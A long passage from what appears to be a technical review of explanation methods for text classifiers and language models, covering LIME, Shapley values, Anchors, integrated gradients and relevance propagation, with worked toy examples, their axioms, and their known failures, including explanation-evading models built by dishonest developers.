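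The standard software makes 5,000 altered versions by default, whatever the length of the text. In 2016, this took under three seconds on a laptop for a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, give the software's formula for the weights:

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − r))² / (2ν²))

Here r is the share of distinct words that are missing, and ν is a width that defaults to 0.25. With a small width, LIME gives almost no weight to versions that lack many words.

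The width has a large effect on the toy model. If LIME sees each of the four possible inputs once, it gives these scores on the log-odds scale:

| Width ν | Weight with one word missing | Weight with both missing | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 2.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.0003 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

With equal weights, each coefficient is the effect of a word averaged over the cases where the other word is present and absent. As the width shrinks, the empty text loses its influence on the fit, and LIME's scores approach those of leave-one-out deletion. The LIME software samples versions of the text at random, which changes how much each version influences the fit, so its scores for such a short text could differ from these.

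A linear model also cannot reproduce an interaction. With equal weights, the fitted model is g = −1 + n, which is wrong by 1 on all four inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear near the text being explained. They suggest measuring the misfit on the altered versions and showing it to the user, which seems a minimum requirement for this kind of explanation.

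The method can still easily reveal a serious fault that can't be seen from a model's accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. The most influential words in one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training texts, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class.

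### Dividing the output among the words

Shapley values start from the empty text and add the words one by one. A word's score is the change in output when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. If "not" comes first in the toy model, it contributes −1 and "bad" then contributes +2. If "bad" comes first, it contributes −2 and "not" then contributes +3. The averages are 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad", which add up to the total change of 1.

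The same average can be written as a sum over every set S of words that does not contain word i:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only this formula has three properties:

- Local accuracy: the scores, together with the output for the empty text, add up to the model's output.
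- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, its score does not fall.

Exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the words, which takes 2ᵐ runs for m words. That is about a million for a text of 20 words, compared with 21 for leave-one-out. The usual solution is to sample random orders of the words. A hundred orders of 20 words need about 2,000 runs, but the estimates contain some noise. In the toy model, "not" contributes either −1 or +3, so its estimate has a standard error of 0.63 after 10 random orders and 0.2 after 100.

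Kernel SHAP samples subsets instead of orders and fits a linear model to the results, as LIME does, but with a different weight for a subset of k words:

π = (m − 1) / [(m choose k) × k × (m − k)]

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full text, which forces the linear model to match the text model's output on both exactly. In a text of four words, a subset of one or three words has a weight of 0.25 and a subset of two has a weight of 0.125. Nearly empty texts therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives nearly empty texts very little weight. Lundberg and Lee show that the regression gives exact Shapley values when it uses these weights and all subsets.

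Equal-weight LIME and Shapley values give the same scores for "not bad" only because the phrase has two words. If a model outputs 1 when three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise, each word has a Shapley value of 1/3 but an equal-weight LIME coefficient of 1/4.

### Finding words that hold the label in place

All these methods give each word a single number, which a reader may wrongly apply to another sentence. If LIME shows that "not" made "This movie is not bad" positive, the reader might expect "not" to help in "This movie is not very good" too. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) therefore search for a small set of words that keeps the label fixed while the rest of the text varies. For "This movie is not bad", the set is "not" and "bad".

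A set A qualifies as an anchor if its precision is high enough:

precision(A) = probability that an altered text containing A gets the original label ≥ 0.95

The best qualifying set is the one with the widest coverage, which is the share of texts that contain all its words. Luo and colleagues consider this focus on word combinations an advantage for readers, since most perturbation methods mark individual tokens.

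The search starts from an empty set and adds one word at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each step. An algorithm allocates most runs to candidates that are hard to tell apart, so the number of runs varies from text to text. The examples in the 2018 paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

According to *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022), the software by default replaces each word outside the anchor with the token "UNK" with probability one half. The 2018 paper instead describes substituting similar words of the same part of speech. Under the default rule, keeping only "not" in the toy model leaves "bad" in place half of the time, so the precision of "not" is 0.5. The precision of "bad" is also 0.5, and the precision of the pair is 1, so the pair is the anchor.

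By default, Anchors replaces each occurrence of a repeated word separately, whereas LIME deletes all occurrences together. Suppose a model calls a review positive if it contains both "cheap" and "good", and "good" occurs five times. All five disappear in only 1 of 32 altered texts, so "cheap" alone has a precision of 0.969 and passes the threshold, and the anchor leaves out "good" even though the model requires it. Lopardo and colleagues prove that such omissions can occur in models built from simple if-then rules. They also prove that words the model ignores never enter the anchor, at least if the search is exhaustive.

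Anchors are least helpful when a decision is close. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model used twelve attributes of a man to estimate a 0.57 probability that he earned over $50,000 a year. The anchor had to include nine of them, so a reader learns little from it except that the case was borderline. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases.

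### Different scores for different questions

For the same phrase and the same model, the methods give the following results:

| Method | What the result describes | "not" | "bad" | Model runs for m words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | the fall in output when only this word is missing | 3 | 2 | m + 1 |
| LIME, equal weights | the word's average effect over the altered texts | 1 | 0 | 5,000 by default |
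| LIME, width 0.25 | the same, but mostly for texts close to the original | 3.00 | 2.00 | 5,000 by default |
| Shapley values | the word's share of the total output | 1 | 0 | 2ᵐ, or fewer with sampling |
| Anchors | words that together are enough for the label | included | included | varies |

These results are all correct, but they answer different questions. The Shapley value of "bad" is 0 because it is the average of −2 and +2, but an editor who deleted the word on that basis would change the label from positive to negative. The reverse happens in the review with "awful" and "dreadful", where leave-one-out gives each word 0, but Shapley values give each 0.5 and either word alone is an anchor.

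Leave-one-out is suited to finding out what would happen if a word were missing. Shapley values are better for dividing a total among the words, and Anchors for predicting the label of similar texts. But a heatmap looks the same whichever method produced it, so readers need to be told what the shading measures.

### Scores that change from run to run

LIME, sampled Shapley values and Anchors all sample texts at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME has sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier argued that weighting the samples makes LIME fairly robust to sampling noise.

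Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients stabilize if the number of samples is large enough. The number their proof requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and includes a factor of e^(10/ν²), which is about 10⁶⁹ at the default width. Far fewer samples may be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee this for the usual 5,000.

Drawing more samples also doesn't help in choosing the width. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, and they know of no principled way to choose between the widths. They do find that LIME gives sensible explanations of linear models and small decision trees, where the right answer is known. For a neural network, it would be prudent to run LIME with several widths and trust only the coefficients whose sign stays the same.

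### Words that occur together

Many words nearly always appear with certain others, as "San" does with "Francisco". Madsen and colleagues warn that the weights of a linear model can become arbitrary when features are correlated in this way. LIME's random deletions reduce this problem because they often remove one word of such a pair and keep the other. But the deletions also produce text that nobody would write, and a model's output on unnatural inputs may be unreliable.

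Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that Shapley values involve the same choice and that both options have problems. One option is to fill the gaps without regard to the remaining words, as Kernel SHAP does in practice, but then the model is run on combinations of words that were not in its training data. The other is to fill them with words that are likely given the remaining ones. This requires a second model of how words go together, and it can give credit to a word that the first model never uses, because that word predicts one that it does use.

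Another drawback of the second option is that the scores depend on how one counts the features. Suppose that software splits "bad" into two pieces, either of which is enough to infer the other, so that there are three players instead of two. The Shapley value of "not" rises from 1 to 1.67, and each piece of "bad" gets −0.33, although the phrase and the model's behavior are the same. Kumar and colleagues give the more serious case of a protected characteristic and a harmless-looking feature that always coincides with it. Two fairness audits of the same model could report different numbers if only one counted the second feature.

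### Whether a fair share is an explanation

Kumar and colleagues also doubt that Shapley values suit models in which features interact. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one has a much larger value than the others. The uniqueness proof doesn't answer this objection, because it shows that no other formula has the chosen properties but not that an explanation should have them.

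Their other objection concerns people who want to act on an explanation. In their example, a person's score depends on one feature, x, as 2 − (x − 1)², and the person's x is 1. Any change to x would lower the score, yet its Shapley value is +2, which might suggest raising it. A Shapley value averages many comparisons, and the person may care about just one of them.

Shapley values are still correct despite these arguments. Each one gives a feature's exact share of the model's output, and for a model that simply adds up the effects of independent features, it also matches the usual reading of the coefficients. Kumar and colleagues accept the use of Shapley values in narrow settings with a clear interpretation. Text is rarely such a setting, because negation and word order create interactions everywhere, so the objection is especially strong for text models.

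### Models built to pass inspection

A dishonest developer can exploit the difference between altered texts and ordinary ones. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and co-authors (2020) built models that discriminate on ordinary inputs but behave differently on the unfamiliar ones Kernel SHAP creates, so that its explanations make the models look fair. Madsen and colleagues report that the attack also works on LIME, and conclude that neither method can be trusted if the developer had malicious intent.

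In a text version, a program that screens job applications might first check whether the text has gaps. If the text is complete, the program rejects applicants whose letters contain "she". If it has gaps, the program decides by qualifications. Nearly all of LIME's altered texts have gaps, so LIME would highlight the qualifications and give "she" a score near zero.

Access to the model's outputs alone therefore does not protect an auditor from deception, just as low attention weights did not prove that a model ignored gender. But perturbation allows a simple defense that attention does not. The auditor can change "she" to "he" throughout a complete letter, which leaves a natural text that the program could not easily recognize as a test. Luo and colleagues discuss such edits as counterfactual explanations, and expect ordinary users to find them more intuitive than scores for single words.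 However, the auditor has to suspect the right word beforehand.

### Inputs reduced to nonsense

One can also delete the unimportant words and see what is left. According to Luo and colleagues, Feng and co-authors (2018) estimated each word's importance from its embedding and gradient, then removed the least important words step by step, stopping before the model's performance suffered. The remaining words made no sense to people, but the models were about as accurate on them as on the full texts.

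Researchers have found similar behavior with other perturbation methods. Luo and colleagues mention a study that applied LIME to question answering and found that a few words of the question were enough for a correct answer. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a system that answers questions about pictures. For a photograph of a dog, the word "What" was an anchor for the answer "dog", so the system gave that answer even to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

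Such models may rely on a few superficial cues, in which case the explanation is faithful and its absurdity is useful information about the model. Alternatively, a model's confidence on a fragment may be weak evidence of how it handled the full sentence. The flowchart question supports the first interpretation for that system, because the question is a complete sentence and the answer is still absurd. For a bare fragment, the two interpretations are harder to separate unless the model was trained on shortened texts, as in the experiments by Hase and co-authors.

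### Deleting passages from a prompt

With large language models, researchers often remove sentences or whole documents instead of words, which greatly reduces the computation. For a prompt with ten retrieved passages, leave-one-out takes 11 runs and exact Shapley values take 1,024. If the software can read the model's probabilities, it does not need to generate new replies. It can append the original reply to each altered prompt and record the probability the model assigns to that reply.

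Leave-one-out has the same problem with passages as with "awful" and "dreadful". If two passages both contain the answer, deleting either one changes little, so leave-one-out may score both as unused. Shapley values avoid this, and *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) lists several recent adaptations of them to the tokens and contexts of language models. A LIME-style surrogate is another option, with passages in place of words and the log-probability of the reply as the output.

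Yang objects that such scores treat the parts of a prompt in isolation and miss the structure of the model's reasoning. He instead changes the numbers, names or conditions in a problem while keeping its method of solution, and combines the model's reasoning on all the variants into a graph. The graph explains the model's reasoning on a type of problem instead of marking words in one prompt. Another language model then used the graph to predict whether the first would solve new problems. On five groups of math problems, its average prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.85, compared with 4.63 when it was given only repeated solutions to the original problem. On five groups of general-knowledge questions, the error also fell on average, but it rose slightly in two groups.

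### Replacing a token with its alternatives

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids gaps in the prompt by averaging over everything that could have stood in a token's place:

score = ln [P(reply | prompt) / P(reply | prompt with this token unknown)]

The lower probability is an average over all tokens in the vocabulary, each weighted by how likely it is given the rest of the prompt. The language model supplies these weights, so the method needs no second model. Suppose a reply has a probability of 0.6 after the original prompt, and the original token has a weight of 0.5. One alternative, with a weight of 0.3, would lower the reply's probability to 0.2, and another, with a weight of 0.2, would lower it to 0.1. The average is 0.38, and the score is ln(0.6/0.38), or about 0.46.

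This corresponds to the second option that Kumar and colleagues describe, filling the gap with what the other words make likely, and it has a matching weakness. The score measures what a token adds to the rest of the prompt, so a predictable token scores close to zero. If the rest of the prompt makes a token 99 percent certain, its score cannot exceed 0.01, even if the reply would be impossible without it. The full average also requires a lot of computation, since it covers two million versions of a 20-token prompt when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The paper tests the method on eight models but only seven prompts.

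### Moving the cost into training

The AT2 method also saves runs, by doing them once in advance. It learns from about 64,000 runs which attention heads predict the effect of deletions. But it requires access to attention weights, and the companies behind many of the strongest models only let users send and receive text.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* addresses this case with two smaller networks. The first learns from a collection of the language model's prompts and replies. It gives a low number, called an energy, to a prompt and reply that belong together and a higher one to mismatched pairs. The second network learns to select the prompt sentences that matter for a chosen part of the reply, by minimizing

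cost = energy(selected sentences, reply part) − energy(other sentences, reply part) + λ × (amount selected)

Only the selected sentences should fit that part of the reply, and the selection should be short. Once trained, the second network scores a new prompt in a single pass, without calling the language model.

The saving changes what the scores mean. A leave-one-out score measures what the language model did when a sentence was missing, while this network estimates which sentences usually go with such a reply. It could therefore select a sentence on the right topic that the language model did not use. The paper describes its method as observational, not causal. During training, the networks can also learn from the language model's replies to shortened prompts, which would bring them closer to real perturbation, but the paper treats this step as optional for standard benchmarks. When a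 single reply matters, deleting the selected sentences and running the language model again would be a way to check the result that takes little compute.

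## Attribution by gradients and relevance propagation

Input perturbation needs at least one extra run of the model for every word it tests. Attribution methods are fast because they score all the tokens in one calculation, working backwards through the network from the output. This calculation, backpropagation, comes from training, where it measures how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. To explain an output, researchers continue it down to the input embeddings. The resulting gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but people usually want to know what a whole word contributed. Attribution methods differ mainly in how they get from the gradient to the word's contribution.

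### From a list of slopes to one score

The gradient for a token contains one slope for each number in its embedding, which makes 768 slopes in the standard version of BERT. One way to reduce them to a single score is to take the length, or norm, of the list:

norm = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d²)

The norm is never negative. It measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change at that position, in whichever direction has the most effect. The other common way multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding:

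gradient × input = g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + g_dx_d

With two-dimensional embeddings, a gradient of (3, −4) has a norm of 5, whatever the word's embedding is. Gradient × input is 6 − 4 = 2 if the embedding is (2, 1), but 12 − 12 = 0 if it is (4, 3). The same position can therefore look important by the norm and irrelevant by gradient × input.

Gradient × input estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant throughout. The estimate is exact for a linear model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) notes that people who build linear models routinely inspect the product of each coefficient and its feature value, and that gradient × input is the natural equivalent for a network.

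In the toy model, s = −n − 2b + 4nb, the slope for "not" is −1 + 4b and the slope for "bad" is −2 + 4n. Both n and b are 1 for "not bad", so gradient × input gives 3 for "not" and 2 for "bad". These scores match those from leave-one-out deletion because s is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so the slope predicts the effect of removing the word. Gradient × input therefore also counts the bonus for the combination twice.

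### Saturation

The gradient is a poor guide to an input's importance when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and co-authors give the example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a function common in neural networks, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. As x rises from 0 to 1, f also rises from 0 to 1, then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so it attributes none of the output to x, although f would be 0 if x were 0.

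The sigmoid causes the same problem at the output. Suppose that a review consists of the word "superb", which gives it log-odds of 6 and a probability of 0.998, and that the log-odds are linear in the embedding. The slope of the probability with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), or about 0.0025, so gradient × input is 0.015. Deleting the word would lower the probability by 0.498. On the log-odds scale both methods give 6, which is a good reason to explain logits rather than probabilities. Explaining logits does not help with flat regions inside the network.

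### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and co-authors' remedy is to measure the slope at many points instead of one. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ that stands for an empty input and moves to the actual input x in a straight line:

score of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average slope for i along the line from x′ to x

The average slope is the integral ∫ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt, with t running from 0 to 1. In the ReLU example, the function's slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives x its full credit of 1. For text, researchers add up the scores of all the numbers in a token's embedding.

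For the toy model with a baseline of zero, both n and b equal t along the line. The slope for "not" is −1 + 4t, which averages 1, and the slope for "bad" is −2 + 4t, which averages 0. Both words lower the score near the baseline, as each does on its own, and raise it near the full phrase.

These are also the Shapley values. The two methods agree for any formula in which each word's variable appears only to the first power, provided the baseline is zero. Real networks bend in more complicated ways, and converting the toy model's output to a probability is enough to separate the methods:

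| Method | "not", log-odds | "bad", log-odds | "not", probability | "bad", probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 2 | 0.612 | 0.462 |
| Gradient × input | 3 | 2 | 0.590 | 0.393 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 0.190 | 0.041 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 0.235 | −0.004 |

On the probability scale, Shapley values and integrated gradients differ even in the sign they give "bad". Sundararajan and co-authors describe a larger difference for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients attribute the whole output to the first number, while Shapley values attribute half to each. They call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

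In a full-sized model the differences can be much greater. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) compared attribution scores with leave-one-out scores in BERT. For integrated gradients, the average correlation was −0.05 on sentences from film reviews and 0.00 on whole reviews. Some difference is expected, because integrated gradients divides up a total while leave-one-out measures single removals, but a correlation of zero is a much larger difference than expected. Part of it may come from the comparison itself. The paper rescaled the scores for each text to add up to 1, and if the scores were signed, a negative total would have reversed every sign.

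### The axioms

Sundararajan and co-authors derived their method from properties that they thought any attribution method should have. Three of them matter most:

- Sensitivity: if the input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output differs too, that feature gets a score other than zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that return the same output for every input get the same scores, however differently they compute it.
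- Completeness: the scores add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline.

The plain gradient fails sensitivity, as the flat ReLU example shows. Completeness implies sensitivity, because if the input and baseline differ in only one feature, that feature must receive the whole difference in output. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness also lets each score count as a portion of the change in output.

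Implementation invariance requires that equivalent models receive the same attribution scores. Luo and colleagues describe it as a requirement that equivalent models have equivalent outputs, but such models have the same outputs by definition. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that without the axiom, scores may reflect the network's architecture instead of the function it computes. This can matter in practice, since two training runs may arrive at different weights for the same function.

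More than one method satisfies all three axioms, since any path from the baseline to the input that never moves backwards gives scores that do. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally, but an average over several paths can also do this. Shapley values are one such average.

### Choosing an empty text

Integrated gradients explain the difference between an input and its baseline, so the scores depend on the baseline. If the toy model's baseline were n = b = 0.5, "not" would still score 1, but "bad" would score 0.5 instead of 0. The total would be 1.5 because the log-odds at the new baseline are −0.5.

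Sundararajan and co-authors use a black picture as the baseline for images. For text they recommend all-zero embeddings, and in a translation model they zeroed everything except the markers for the start and end of the sentence. They concede that a zero embedding is not a valid input to a text model, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero vector stands for the least important word possible. This is plausible but does not ensure that the model treats a zero vector as an absent word. Hase and co-authors' objection to untrained mask tokens also applies here, and the points between the baseline and the input are not words either.

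They also advise choosing a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores explain the output itself rather than its difference from the baseline's output. A low output is not enough, because tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture of a microscope can make an image model give it a score of zero for "elephant", and using that picture as the baseline would leave traces of it in the explanation.

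Madsen and colleagues trained the language model Steerling-8B with a mask token, which gives it a baseline that it learned to treat as missing information. For ordinary models, it would be sensible to compute the scores with several baselines and check which conclusions hold for all of them.

In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over equally spaced points. Sundararajan and co-authors found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for translation. The approximation can be checked because, by completeness, the scores should add up to a known number. For the toy model, their formula with 20 points gives scores of 1.1 and 0.1, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1. With 100 points, it gives 1.02 and 0.02.

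### Passing relevance back through the layers

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a different approach, which they developed for image classifiers. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the output score as an amount of relevance and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides their shares in turn, until it reaches the input. The total stays the same at every layer:

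output score = total relevance in the top layer = … = total relevance of the input

*What is relevant in a text document?* applies relevance propagation to text. A word with positive relevance supports the label, one with negative relevance counts against it, and one with relevance near zero has little effect.

In a layer that adds up weighted inputs, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

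Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (z₁ⱼ + z₂ⱼ + … )] × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the amount input i contributed to neuron j. If two inputs contributed 3 and −1 to a neuron with a relevance of 4, they receive 6 and −2. Software adds a small ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), relevance passes unchanged through activation functions that act on one neuron at a time, such as ReLU. In a network with only linear layers, this gives the same result as leave-one-out.

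Multiplication needs its own rule, and a common one gives each factor half of the product's relevance. The toy model's output of 1 is the sum of −1 from "not", −2 from "bad" and 4 from their product. Each word gets 2 from the product, so "not" scores 1 and "bad" scores 0, the same scores as with integrated gradients.

This agreement depends on how the formula is written, because rewriting it can change the scores without changing any output. The same toy model can be computed as s = n(4b − 1) − 2b. The product is then 1 × 3 = 3, and each factor gets 1.5. The factor 4b − 1 is the sum of 4 from "bad" and −1 from the constant, so its 1.5 is split in proportion into 2 and −0.5. After subtracting 2 for the last term, "bad" still scores 0, but "not" now scores 1.5 and the constant scores −0.5.

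LRP therefore violates implementation invariance, as does DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input. Sundararajan et al. had shown this for LRP in networks with ReLU. You et al. show it for multiplication, using the function x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, whose product is 24. A network that multiplies the first two numbers first gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, whereas one that multiplies the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline would give 8 each in both cases.

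### AttnLRP and the attention layer

Each attention layer in a transformer performs two multiplications, queries by keys and then attention weights by values, with a softmax in between. Some early versions of LRP for transformers left out the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately after the attention layer.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) rewrites gradient × input as a form of relevance propagation, which shows where the total relevance stops being constant. It traces the problem to the attention heads and to LayerNorm, a step that rescales each token's representation. Its remedy for attention, known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values.

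Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also send relevance through the weights. For one position, their procedure has three steps:

1. Split the relevance of the layer's output equally between the attention weights and the values.
2. Move the weights' share back through the softmax. If token i has the score sᵢ, the weight αᵢ and the relevance Rᵢ, its score receives sᵢ × (Rᵢ − αᵢ × total relevance of the weights).
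3. Split the relevance of each score equally between the query and the key.

In the review made up of "awful" and a full stop, the full stop had an attention score of 1.39 and a weight of 0.8, while "awful" had a score of 0 and a weight of 0.2. The full stop contributed 0.08 to the log-odds and "awful" contributed −0.6, and CP-LRP returns exactly these numbers. But the full stop also draws weight away from "awful". Without it, the log-odds would fall from −0.52 to −3, so its leave-one-out score is +2.48.

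AttnLRP captures some of this. The values receive half of each contribution, 0.04 for the full stop and −0.3 for "awful", and the weights receive the other half. Step 2 gives the full stop's score 1.39 × (0.04 + 0.8 × 0.26), or 0.34, and gives the score of "awful" nothing. Half of the 0.34 goes to the full stop's key, so the full stop ends up with 0.21 and "awful" with −0.3. The signs are right, but the result still greatly understates the full stop's effect. To follow the attention weights, AttnLRP uses an approximate softmax rule that loses relevance, so strict conservation fails and the total is no longer −0.52.

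Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, Mixtral, Flan-T5 and image transformers, and report that it was more faithful than the alternatives. It also takes little compute. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an implementation that multiplies the input by a modified gradient and needs one backward pass.

You and co-authors got more mixed results. In BERT, AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 on single sentences, compared with 0.52 for the older CP-LRP. On whole reviews the two were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Ignoring the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. You and co-authors suggest that the approximation fails when attention is spread evenly, because it then divides relevance evenly too, even if removing one particular token would have a large effect. They tested only BERT and small artificial networks, and they removed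 tokens by hiding them from attention, which may produce inputs unlike the training data.

*Revisiting LRP* identifies another omission in existing versions of LRP, which gave no relevance to a token's position even though a transformer receives it along with the token's identity. The rules therefore did not conserve total relevance, and they missed cases where word order mattered.

Researchers already use AttnLRP to study prompts. In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a prompt shape the code that a language model writes. They computed the relevance of every prompt token for each token of the code and averaged the results. Example code and the instructions attached to it had the most influence. They then put established algorithms into their prompts and achieved the best average rank in five of six comparisons with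 other methods. The scores therefore led to a useful idea, but better examples might have improved the code even if the scores had been wrong.

### Faithfulness in the survey and in the axioms

Luo and colleagues write that attribution methods "hardly consider the faithfulness and the comprehensibility" of an interpretation, compared with the other three families. The claim about faithfulness is hard to reconcile with their own account of integrated gradients, which they introduce through the axioms of sensitivity and implementation invariance. Both axioms are meant to make the scores depend only on what the model computes. Conservation in LRP has a similar purpose. Neither attention weights nor leave-one-out scores have to account for the output in a comparable way.

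Sundararajan and co-authors chose axioms because they distrusted the available tests. If removing the top-ranked pixels lowers a score, the ranking may be good, or the network may never have seen such a picture. If an attribution map looks strange, either the method or the model could be at fault. The researchers found no experiment that could separate these explanations, and they argue that axioms at least rule out faults in the method.

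This claims too much, because a method can satisfy every axiom and still mislead about a particular question. A model with log-odds s = n ignores "bad" completely, yet integrated gradients give it scores of 1 and 0, the same as for the toy model, where deleting "bad" would change the label. Gradient × input fails completeness but distinguishes the two models, giving 1 and 0 for the new model and 3 and 2 for the toy model. The survey could more fairly say that researchers have considered the faithfulness of this family of methods at length but have not ensured it.

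### Random weights

An explanation of a trained model should change if the model loses what it learned. Adebayo and co-authors turned this into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's weights with random numbers, all at once, layer by layer from the top, or in a single layer, and compared the explanations before and after. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes another version, which compares the explanations of a model trained on the correct labels with those of a model trained on shuffled ones.

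Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, produced maps that hardly depended on the weights or the training data. Such a map may look convincing because it traces the edges in a picture, but it cannot help debug the model. By contrast, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that maps from methods with unmodified gradients did change when an image classifier's weights were randomized.

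*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a handwritten 3 still visible in a gradient × input map after randomization, and LRP maps that keep the outline of a bird. Black pixels have a value of zero, so multiplying by the input gives them a score of zero whatever the gradient is, and the shape of the digit remains. This need not contradict the other result, since the order of the scores can change completely while the outline stays recognizable.

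In text, the length of a word's embedding could have an effect similar to that of an object's outline in an image. If the embeddings keep their trained values, words with long vectors will tend to get large scores from gradient × input even when the rest of the network is random. A heatmap that picks out content words may therefore look plausible partly because of the embeddings, rather than the decision it is meant to explain. Anyone with access to the weights can check this by randomizing the upper layers and recomputing the heatmap.

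### A limit on complete methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem with identical scores is general. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

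Suppose that a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly, and sees only the scores. Let u be the user's chance of being right in the least favorable model where it rises, and v the same chance for models where it falls. The theorem says that

u + v ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the scores are not guaranteed to be better than guessing. The same holds for any two kinds of behavior near the input, such as reacting to a feature and not reacting to it at all.

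The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but have the same scores. For example, suppose two models each have one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first is f(x) = x, and the second rises as 3x up to x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − x. Both are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 for each. Yet increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first and lowers the second. The plain gradient correctly indicates these directions, since it is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second.

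The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range the question is about. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behavior near the input with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and the scores are reliable for linear models.

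The theorem concerns the worst case, and Bilodeau and co-authors accept that training may not produce such awkward models. They therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables, three of images and none of text. They tested how well attributions show which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the model reacts to a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

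The first condition also raises a difficulty for text. Readers usually ask what would happen without a word, rather than after a slight change to an embedding. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof extends to features with more than a few possible values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. The theorem may therefore not apply directly to the most common question about a heatmap. The practical problem remains, as the comparison between the toy model and s = n showed.

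The theorem also assumes that the user has only the scores. Someone who can run the model can test it directly, as Bilodeau and co-authors recommend. If the output cannot change faster than the input, their formula implies that five runs would have a 92 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent change in the output when one feature varies by up to 5 percent. Testing ten features together would take about 20,000 runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Attribution can still help to decide which words to test. It led Sundararajan and co-authors to suspect that a model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, which anyone could check by changing the name.

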